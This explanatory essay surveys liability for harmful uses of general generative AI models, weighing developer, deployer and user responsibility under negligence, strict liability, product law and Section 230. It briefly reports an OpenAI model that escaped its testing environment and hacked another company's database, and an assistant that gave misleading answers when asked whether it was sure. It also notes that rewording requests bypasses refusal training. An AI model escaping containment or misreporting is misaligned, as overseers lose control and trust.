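# Harmful and unforeseen uses of general generative models, and who is responsible for them

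## What general generative models are and why their uses cannot be listed in advance

A general generative model, also called a foundation model or a general-purpose AI model, is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video in answer to almost any request. Its developer trains it on very broad data, much of it from the internet, and the same program can then summarise a lease, draw a cartoon or write software. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use such systems in daily life.

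Some people who use generative models set out to do harm. Others mean no harm but get an output that hurts them or someone else. Lawyers, engineers and legislators disagree about whether responsibility should lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or the person who made the request. The disagreement would be easier to settle if developers could list every use of a model before releasing it, but they cannot because of how they build the models.

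### Narrow and general models

A narrow model does one job. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default collects records of past borrowers, each labelled with what happened, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. It then tests the model on records it held back and counts the mistakes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that a narrow task helps evaluators because it determines what to measure, the inputs stay within known bounds, and someone else with the same data can repeat the test. Developer and customer often design the system together, so both know what it is for and can foresee serious harms, such as a wrongly refused loan.

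The developer of a general model begins with a mass of text and no particular job. In the first stage, pre-training, software hides a word or cuts a passage off, and the model guesses what is missing. The passage itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything and the developer can use billions or trillions of examples. After wrong guesses an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on each other, and the guesses slowly improve. (Image models learn by a different exercise, though again without a particular job in view.)

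*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) argues that models trained to guess words learn more than fluent prose because good guesses depend on other skills. Suppose a story mentions a chest containing only a key, and the hero takes the key. The hero cannot then lift an apple out of the chest, so a model that predicts the next sentence well must represent, in some form, that the chest is now empty. Predicting what a character will say next likewise requires some grasp of what that character knows and wants. Nobody trained the models for either skill, and the range of skills that emerged surprised even the people who built them.

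Nolfi thought the list of such skills was probably finite, because understanding human text should not require abilities that humans lack. His argument applied to models that only predict text, and he saw no such limit for programs that learn by trial and error. Developers have since combined the two methods. After pre-training, they reward a model for answers that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check.

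Developers also use this later stage, post-training, to train a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The model is still general afterwards. A second company can fine-tune it (train it further on the company's own examples) without knowing how the first company built it. Wang and colleagues point out that the first company may not know what the second intends to do with the model.

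### Four features of large models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave an early account of why the consequences of these models are hard to foresee. It named four features: general performance that improves smoothly with scale, specific abilities that can appear abruptly, open-ended inputs, and open-ended outputs.

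A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, data and computing power together. The decline follows a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic), so a company can estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Ganguli and colleagues saw this as a strong incentive to build ever larger models.

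But loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and an average can change steadily while its parts change abruptly. They compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than conditions on a given day. Their clearest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

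These numbers no longer describe what models can do. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the earlier numbers still raise the worry that if a harmless ability can appear without warning, a harmful one might too.

### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and an answer earns a mark only when every digit is right. If the digits are independent (not strictly true, but close enough here), the model gets an answer of *L* digits right with probability *p* to the power *L*. Steady progress on single digits can then look like a sudden jump in the score on whole sums. For five-digit answers,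 the score is about 3% when *p* is 0.5, 59% when it is 0.9 and 95% when it is 0.99.

They tested this on the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted how many digits needed correcting, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. Larger test sets also showed that the small models had sometimes been right, but too rarely to show up in a short test. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing marking schemes accounted for more than 92% of the sudden abilities that other researchers had reported.

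That removed many of the jumps, but some have been harder to remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right answer. Although this measure is continuous, they still found that performance began to rise sharply once the loss reached a certain threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objected to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result falls below the statistic's cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

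Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that draws on both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested whether each could add numbers longer than those in its training data. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that could and models that could not, even under a continuous measure. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Because researchers usually plot only one training run at each size, a lucky run after several unlucky ones looks like a threshold.

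In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that chance also plays a part within training. Among models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs. It appeared earlier on average in the larger models, and some of the small ones never gained it. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because repeating a large training run many times would cost too much.

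Irregular progress is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. They allow that better measurement may eventually reduce some of this irregularity.

The way answers are marked therefore explains part of what Ganguli and colleagues saw, and chance in training probably explains some more. The dispute matters less for responsibility than one might expect, for two reasons. A person who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so answers can suddenly become much more useful even while the underlying skill grows steadily. And a smooth curve can be drawn only for an ability that somebody has thought to test.

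### Open-ended inputs and outputs

Users can type anything into a general model, and some of its abilities stay unknown until someone types a request that reveals them. The video game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues observe that this product, built for one purpose, still had the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

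Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which criminal defendants will offend again, a use they think nobody should adopt. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the answers with those of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that critics had already shown to be inaccurate and racially biased. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The exact figures deserve little weight because, as Ganguli and colleagues warn, data of this kind contain many errors. It matters more that a model nobody had built for this task did it about as accurately, and as unfairly, as a program designed for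 it.

Outputs are also open-ended, even when the request is fixed. Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive. It replied with a list of offences by other AI systems, got several of the facts wrong, and gave misleading answers when they asked whether it was sure. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

Testing before release helps only up to a point. Bengio and colleagues report that rewording a harmful request has been enough to get past a model's training to refuse it. They also describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models. Developers draw up lists of likely harms,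 but no list covers every request, every later modification and every setting in which someone will use the model.

### Dual use

An ability without a set purpose can serve good or bad ends, which is usually called dual use. In the narrow sense used in export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications, and US rules group terrorism and weapons of mass destruction with the military ones. In the wide sense, the term covers any technology that people can use for good or bad purposes. The wide sense suits generative models better because some of their harmful uses, such as forging nude images of people, are not military.

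Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, think the wide sense of "dual-use" is too wide on its own. Kitchen knives would qualify, because they are necessary everyday tools and, according to figures they cite, are used in at least half of knife crimes. Yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing, so the possibility of misuse alone does not determine whether the maker is responsible.

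Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a further condition, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use, and the comparison with the knife fails on this condition. They prefer a comparison with research on viruses, such as the experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals, which the scientists defended as essential to public health. They would put research on powerful generative models in the same class, partly because of misuses that no current risk assessment foresees.

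Help with a weapon that could kill thousands plainly meets their condition. A fabricated sexual image of one woman does not meet it on its own, but it may if one counts every image the same tool produces.

### Misuse and malfunction

Dual use is a property of the technology. Whether a given harm is misuse or malfunction depends on what people wanted from it. Misuse is harm that the user intends, and malfunction is harm from an output that nobody wanted. Bengio and colleagues sort risks in much the same way, with a third heading for effects of widespread use, such as job losses. Five kinds of use, in order, lead from an honest user whom an error harms to a user who means to do harm:

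1. A lawyer asks a model to draft a court filing, and the draft cites cases that do not exist.
2. Someone asks about a politician, and the answer accuses the politician of a crime that never took place.
3. A campaign or a foreign government uses a model to write false stories, or to imitate a candidate's voice, in order to mislead voters.
4. A user turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image without that person's consent.
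5. A user who is planning an attack asks a model how to make a bomb.

Some cases do not fit the definitions neatly. A voter who shares a false story in good faith spreads a harm that somebody else intended. A model trained to refuse questions about bombs may answer one anyway, which is what the user wanted but not what the developer intended. Judged by the user's intention, this is misuse, but a claim against the developer would probably concern the model's failure to refuse.

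### Developer, deployer, user and the law

Harm from a model usually involves several parties. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model. The deployer builds it into a product, and the user makes the request. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, develops GPT-5, a model, and deploys ChatGPT, a product that combines models with a chat window, web access and content filters. In the case of the game AI Dungeon, OpenAI trained GPT-3, the game's makers adapted it, and the players typed the requests. When players steered the game away from its subject, one could have argued that any of the three was responsible.

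A party's legal role can change. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes a provider. In the US, Wang and colleagues expect the courts' rule for component makers to fit generative models badly. Under that rule, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product only if the part was defective, the part became defective when another company built it in, or the maker was substantially involved in building it in. The rule assumes that the part remains recognisable as a part, but fine-tuning alters the model itself, so a court would have to work out who changed what and which change led to the harm. If the model's weights are open, anyone can download and alter them, so the developer may not know who the other parties are.

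Negligence is legal fault for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that a careful developer, deployer or user would have acted differently, which is hard while the industry has few settled standards of care.

A kind of harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected it. Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a bedrock limit on liability and connect it with the law's reluctance to hold the creators of telephones responsible for crimes that people organise by phone.

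Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product is responsible for the harm it causes, often without proof that the maker was careless. Every company in the chain of sale can be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves the companies to settle among themselves who finally pays.

Section 230 is a US law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. A social network can rely on it when a user posts a libel, but it is much less clear that a developer can when its own model generates the libel.

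## The view that the developer should answer for harmful uses

People who think a developer should answer for harmful uses usually also hold the user responsible. If a man uses a model to forge a sexual image of a colleague, he is responsible for it on any view. They argue that the company that trained the model should answer for it too, because it made most of the decisions that came before his request. It chose the training data and could have left some of it out. It also decided how thoroughly to train the model to refuse, what filters to add, and when to release the model and to whom.

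A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps much of this control after release. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the developer can watch for dangerous requests, suspend an account, or retrain the model when a flaw is discovered. A developer that posts the weights for anyone to download has also made a choice, which is to give up that control permanently.

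The developer also profits from a model's breadth, since a model that does more things attracts more customers. The idea that whoever profits from something should pay for the damage it causes goes back at least to *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case about a traction engine, which Ramakrishnan cites. The court reasoned that if the engine made money, its owner could afford to compensate the victim, and if it did not, the public was better off without it. But the defendant was using the engine himself, whereas a developer lets other people use its model, and much of the disagreement in this area comes from that difference.

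Another argument for developer liability is the cost of prevention. Legal economists call the party that can avoid a harm at the least expense the cheapest cost avoider, and many of them would hold that party liable. The woman in the forged image could have protected herself only by keeping every photograph of herself off the internet, while a developer can build one filter and spread its cost over millions of requests. Developers also tend to know what can go wrong. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, describe how researchers routinely red-team models, testing them for harmful outputs ranging from false accusations to instructions for a nuclear weapon.

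Some critics think that companies prefer to talk about users for this reason. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* compares this to climate campaigns that urged people to change their habits, although individual choices have limited effect. English law does not usually hold one person liable for failing to stop another from causing harm, but it allows exceptions. An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that AI companies should be liable under these exceptions, even when a third party uses the model maliciously.

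### The appeal to generality

The usual reply is that a general model is a tool, and that toolmakers are not responsible for what people do with their tools. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares model developers to the developers of web browsers, calculators and word processors. None of them can prevent every harmful use of their products. If the law made them liable, Howard argues, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools.

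*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that in the United States, providers of platform technologies have long had strong protection against liability for misuse, because so many harms can be traced back to such basic technologies. Holding providers liable for all of these harms would, at the extreme, make them liable for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

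In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the appeal to generality puzzling, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some of its uses are harmful. A company that sold only a program for forging nude images could hardly deny responsibility for the results. Adding a translator and a spreadsheet to the program would not reduce the harm to the people depicted. Grimmelmann and Widder accept that the appeal is sometimes persuasive, identify six factors that explain when, and use them to analyse generative AI.

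Generality might matter for a technical reason. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, because it can do little except make toast. A computer can do many things, and nobody knows a simple and reliable way to remove the harmful ones without damaging the flexibility that makes it useful. The same is true of a generative model. This is a good argument against demanding perfect prevention, but a weaker one against demanding cheap, partial measures, which are all that most advocates of liability want.

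Howard's comparison also fits some models better than others. The maker of a word processor never sees a blackmailer's letter, and the program does not compose it. A company that runs a chatbot receives each request and generates the reply on its own machines. A developer of open weights is closer to the maker of the word processor because it does not see how people use the model after they download it, though the model still generates the text.

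### Section 230 and who provides the words

An American court may have to decide whether Section 230 bars a lawsuit against a developer before it can consider whether the developer took enough care. Section 230 protects a company from liability only for content that others supply, and the company loses that protection for anything it helped to create or develop, even in part. Henderson and colleagues argue that whether AI output is protected depends on the technical details of how a system produces it.

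If a system only quotes web pages word for word, much as a search engine does, its operator has a strong argument that the words belong to someone else. A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation looks up web pages and then summarizes them. The facts may come from the pages, but the model writes the summary and may introduce mistakes that the pages did not contain. The argument for immunity is weakest when a model composes an answer from its weights alone. For example, Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that their co-author Mark Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, which probably explains the association, but no other person had provided the accusation.

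A developer that pays people to rate answers and trains its model on their ratings has shaped the content more than one that doesn't. A court that read Section 230 strictly could therefore treat the more careful developer as more of an author and deny it protection.

Losing immunity does not make a developer liable. Henderson and colleagues examine defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death, and find many obstacles to liability in each. Some of these claims depend on what the speaker knew or intended, and a model has no intentions in the legal sense, so a court has to decide whose state of mind counts. They oppose blanket immunity, including the accidental immunity that would result if every claim failed on such points, but they also caution against broad liability. They would prefer courts to consider the design of each system, so that developers have a legal incentive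 to invest in particular measures that make models more trustworthy. This approach creates uncertainty, because neither a developer nor a victim can know whether the developer is liable until a court has studied the system.

Courts have settled little since then. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims that treated the app as a product to proceed. The ruling left the Section 230 question open, and no jury weighed the evidence because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones. Similar suits against OpenAI followed, most of them over a chatbot's replies to a vulnerable user, which is closer to malfunction than to misuse. Other plaintiffs have sued over false statements, and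 over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

### How a court would judge a missing safeguard

Where a suit can go ahead, the ordinary standard is negligence. Ramakrishnan observes that it is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongs that people do to each other outside a contract) that clearly applies to AI developers today. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a comparison of costs. It is careless to omit a precaution if

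*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the loss without the precaution and with it. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but it shows what they are weighing.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 3%. The expected loss falls by $3.5 million, from $5 million to $1.5 million. This saving is more than the filter costs, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. Now suppose the filter also blocks lawful requests (researchers call this over-refusal), and the users who made them lose $2 million worth of useful answers. The full cost is then $4 million, which exceeds the saving, so the developer may reasonably leave the filter out. The filter is worth adding only if the lost answers are worth less than $1.5 million. Nobody can measure their value very precisely,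 so a trial might well depend on rival experts' estimates of it.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. In the example, it would expect to pay $5 million in damages without the filter. The filter would cost it $2 million and reduce expected damages to $1.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million. The developer would therefore install the filter in both versions of the example, because the lost answers cost only its users money. In the second version, that leaves society $500,000 worse off. A negligence rule avoids this mistake, but it leaves the victims with an expected loss of $5 million and nobody careless to claim it from.

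### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan bases much of his argument on lawful uses of this kind, which he calls externalised benefits, meaning good effects that the developer is not paid for. Most scholars of AI liability have preferred stricter rules, but many were writing about narrow systems such as self-driving cars, whose misuses are easier to foresee and insure against.

He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to repay the wallet's owner, even though it had only released a model that teaches well. The same rule would affect a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will train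 the model to say too little to everyone else. Making it pay only when the decision to answer was unjustified would bring its interest much closer to the public's.

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that if AI development brings benefits its makers cannot charge for, governments should subsidise those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave liability to deal with the harms. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model tells someone asking about medicine. The company would collect the subsidy and still gain by training the model to refuse, unless officials could attach payments to particular answers in particular circumstances. This objection seems right, but it is weaker against a strict rule that applied only to a few very dangerous abilities.

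Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law also has gaps. American law usually imposes no duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a badly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation, the victim may have no claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a plain malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide, so that the family would not first have to work out how the company tested its model.

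Ramakrishnan leaves open how far any of this should apply to deliberate misuse. Judges have long ruled that some sellers have no duty to guard against bad customers. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that a buyer has a driving licence. He expects that courts will need similar limits for AI, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

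### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil begins with a neighbour's pet tiger. If it bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation however good the cage was. The same applies to someone who blasts with dynamite near your house. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. Weil thinks building the most advanced AI systems belongs in the same class. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that courts could make that extension themselves, or state legislatures could instruct them to.

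Weil objects to negligence mainly because it focuses courts on missing precautions. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so the victim loses. Even if the developer tested too little, the victim has to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard with a system whose workings nobody fully understands.

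Ramakrishnan thinks that this misdescribes the law. A court can find that releasing the model was itself careless, as courts have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. A company that told a jury it had released a dangerous system it could not control would risk punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence in such a case. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Ramakrishnan also notes that judges often relax the burden of proving causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims.

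He is more convincing about cases where a model does something outrageous. Weil's point holds up better in less shocking cases, where a jury might accept that the testing was decent and the harm was bad luck. The question then is who should pay for the bad luck, and economic arguments about incentives do not settle it.

Weil's comparison to dynamite also has a weakness, because the person liable for a dynamite blast is the one who set it off. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on those who sell dangerous things, including guns, rather than use them. Strict liability would therefore fit a developer whose own system ran out of control better than one whose customer planned an attack. He adds that courts would struggle to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers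 and defenders, and it stops being uncommon as more companies offer it.

### Losses too large to pay

Both men worry about disasters that would bankrupt the developer. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better in such cases, because a company that takes care may avoid liability altogether, while under strict liability it would be liable even if it took care.

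He illustrates the point with a developer worth $5 billion and a possible disaster that would cost $200 billion. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The table shows the developer's average cost for each choice, including the programme itself and the chance of losing all its assets. For the two negligence columns, he assumes that a jury would excuse the developer if it had adopted at least the programme named there.

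| Programme | Its cost | Chance of disaster | Strict liability | Negligence, if juries require advanced | Negligence, if juries require comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $200m |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and averts another $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if juries required no more than that. If they required the comprehensive programme, it would return to the basic one and accept the risk of liability. So Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can do better than strict liability here, but on his own figures the company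 would not adopt the comprehensive programme under either rule.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to solve the problem with punitive damages, which courts would add to compensation for smaller accidents that a company can pay for. These damages would not require malice or recklessness. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe through the same flaw. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. If courts add $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an extra expected cost of 10% of that, or $10 million, before any catastrophe happens. The calculation works only if courts can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The scheme also wouldn't cover a catastrophe that happens without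 a smaller accident first.

### A reason not to look

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability in general can discourage developers from investigating risks. An investigation creates documents that can later help a plaintiff show that the developer's model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation to avoid investigating. Regulators can demand tests of cars and chemicals anyway, but AI developers face much less of this, even though most of the relevant expertise is inside their companies and the public depends on them to find out what the risks are.

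He thinks that strict liability would make this worse in one respect. When a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, the case depends mostly on proving causation, so evidence of causation is more damaging. His example is a company deciding how to release a model that could help with cyberattacks. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, a victim may never discover which model was involved. Liability can thus favour the riskier form of release. A negligence rule partly corrects this, since a jury may count the choice of release against the company.

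The argument draws on economic theory and experience in other industries, and nobody has measured the effect among AI developers. Some evidence counts against it. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, although its lawyers would probably have preferred not to disclose this. Lawsuits also bring out allegations that might otherwise have stayed private, such as the Raine family's claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Still, Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough alone, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check that they do.

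### Treating AI as a product

Product liability requires a defect but often not carelessness, which places it between negligence and full strict liability. Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. He is open to calling AI models products, but warns that this would leave out harms that involve no sale. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model that had not been sold to anyone escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database. Stolen weights and many open releases also involve no sale.

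In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under a federal law based on product liability. It was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026. California has adopted two narrower measures, barring defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously and giving people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. By contrast, members of Congress sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) objected in *The Case for AI Liability* that the moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a vacuum.

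In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The injured person must still prove a defect, but courts may presume one after an obvious malfunction, or when a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

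The directive compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss or an invasion of privacy by itself. A bomb victim could therefore try to show that the model that gave the bomb-making instructions was defective. A lawyer who loses a client because a model invented court cases could not claim. A woman whose face appears in a forged sexual image could claim only if a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury.

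## The view that the user should answer, and the case from free expression

People who would hold the user responsible point to the user's decision to do harm. If a man uses a model to write an email that tricks a pensioner out of her savings, he chose the victim, sent the lie and kept the money. The company that trained the model knew neither of them. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when someone freely and deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, we usually trace the harm back to the exploiter and no further.

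The user also supplies the context, which often decides whether an output is lawful. A letter demanding money can be blackmail or a routine request to pay a debt. An imitation of an actor's voice can amuse an audience or trick his bank into transferring money. The output may be the same in both cases, and only the user knows its purpose.

The pensioner's case doesn't need a new law either. Fraud, threats, blackmail and harassment are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, and punishing him doesn't restrict the millions of people who write honest emails with the same model. Even the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, which supporters of developer liability rely on, can be used to hold the user responsible, since he could have prevented the harm at no expense by not writing the email. Companies sometimes act on this view, as xAI did when it sued a user.

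### Whether a model can recognise misuse

If only the user knows what an output is for, a safeguard inside the model lacks the most important fact. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails people a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the recipient should open a file. Because the harmful part is the file, which the model never receives, a developer could make the model refuse every phishing email only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

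Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so a developer could keep the model from helping at all only by making it refuse every question about bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. These users don't have to trick the model into breaking its rules, so better refusal training would not stop them.

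The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor first put sexual images made without consent in the same class, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown consented. They still think a developer can reasonably block all nudes, because honest users lose much less from that than from a ban on emails.

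Given this concession, a model's lack of context no longer settles whether its developer should add a safeguard, because the answer also depends on how much lawful use the safeguard would block. O'Keefe (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

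The argument was also strongest when models mostly wrote text for people to use elsewhere. Many people now run models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent that builds the fake login page, sends the emails and collects the passwords receives every part of the scheme as input, and its developer can train it to stop. A careful criminal can still split the work among several accounts or models. On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices, which suggests that their point is less reassuring than it was.

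Narayanan and Kapoor think that because developers profit from beneficial uses, they have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful ones, though the essay is sometimes cited as a defence of developers. They add that the law has no tool to enforce this duty. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some users.

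### Defences outside the model

The essay's main practical advice is to put defences where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) applies the same thinking to society as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In the newer essay, the three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect human institutions to change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

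They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, one developer's refusal cannot keep an ability from everyone, and society needs other defences. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, including alignment (training models to behave as intended). They consider resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these and want it to become central.

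Resilience is a plan for limiting harm, and it leaves open who should pay for it. If anyone can fake a video, courts, newspapers and banks have to spend more on checking what is real. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2024 that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. Someone who accepts the whole case for resilience could support either taxing developers to recover some of that cost or leaving it with the public.

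### Regulating uses instead of models

Lawmakers can apply the same reasoning by writing rules for what people do with AI, which Wang and colleagues recommend as the normal approach. One model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce software, and each use has its own risks and often its own regulator. A rule for the model itself can't account for these differences. It can use technical measures, such as the computing power used in training, which regulators like because they are easy to check. But a threshold for computing power can exclude a model that spreads misinformation because it took little computing power to train, while including a climate model that took a lot.

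Rules that restrict a technique also encourage people to switch to another. When European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the restricted ones.

They would accept technical rules for models as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. Possible examples are rules to stop models from helping with biological weapons and rules requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people made without consent. They also say that developers should not be exempt from responsibility for what happens downstream, since developers keep control over the systems they release and a few of them hold great market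 power.

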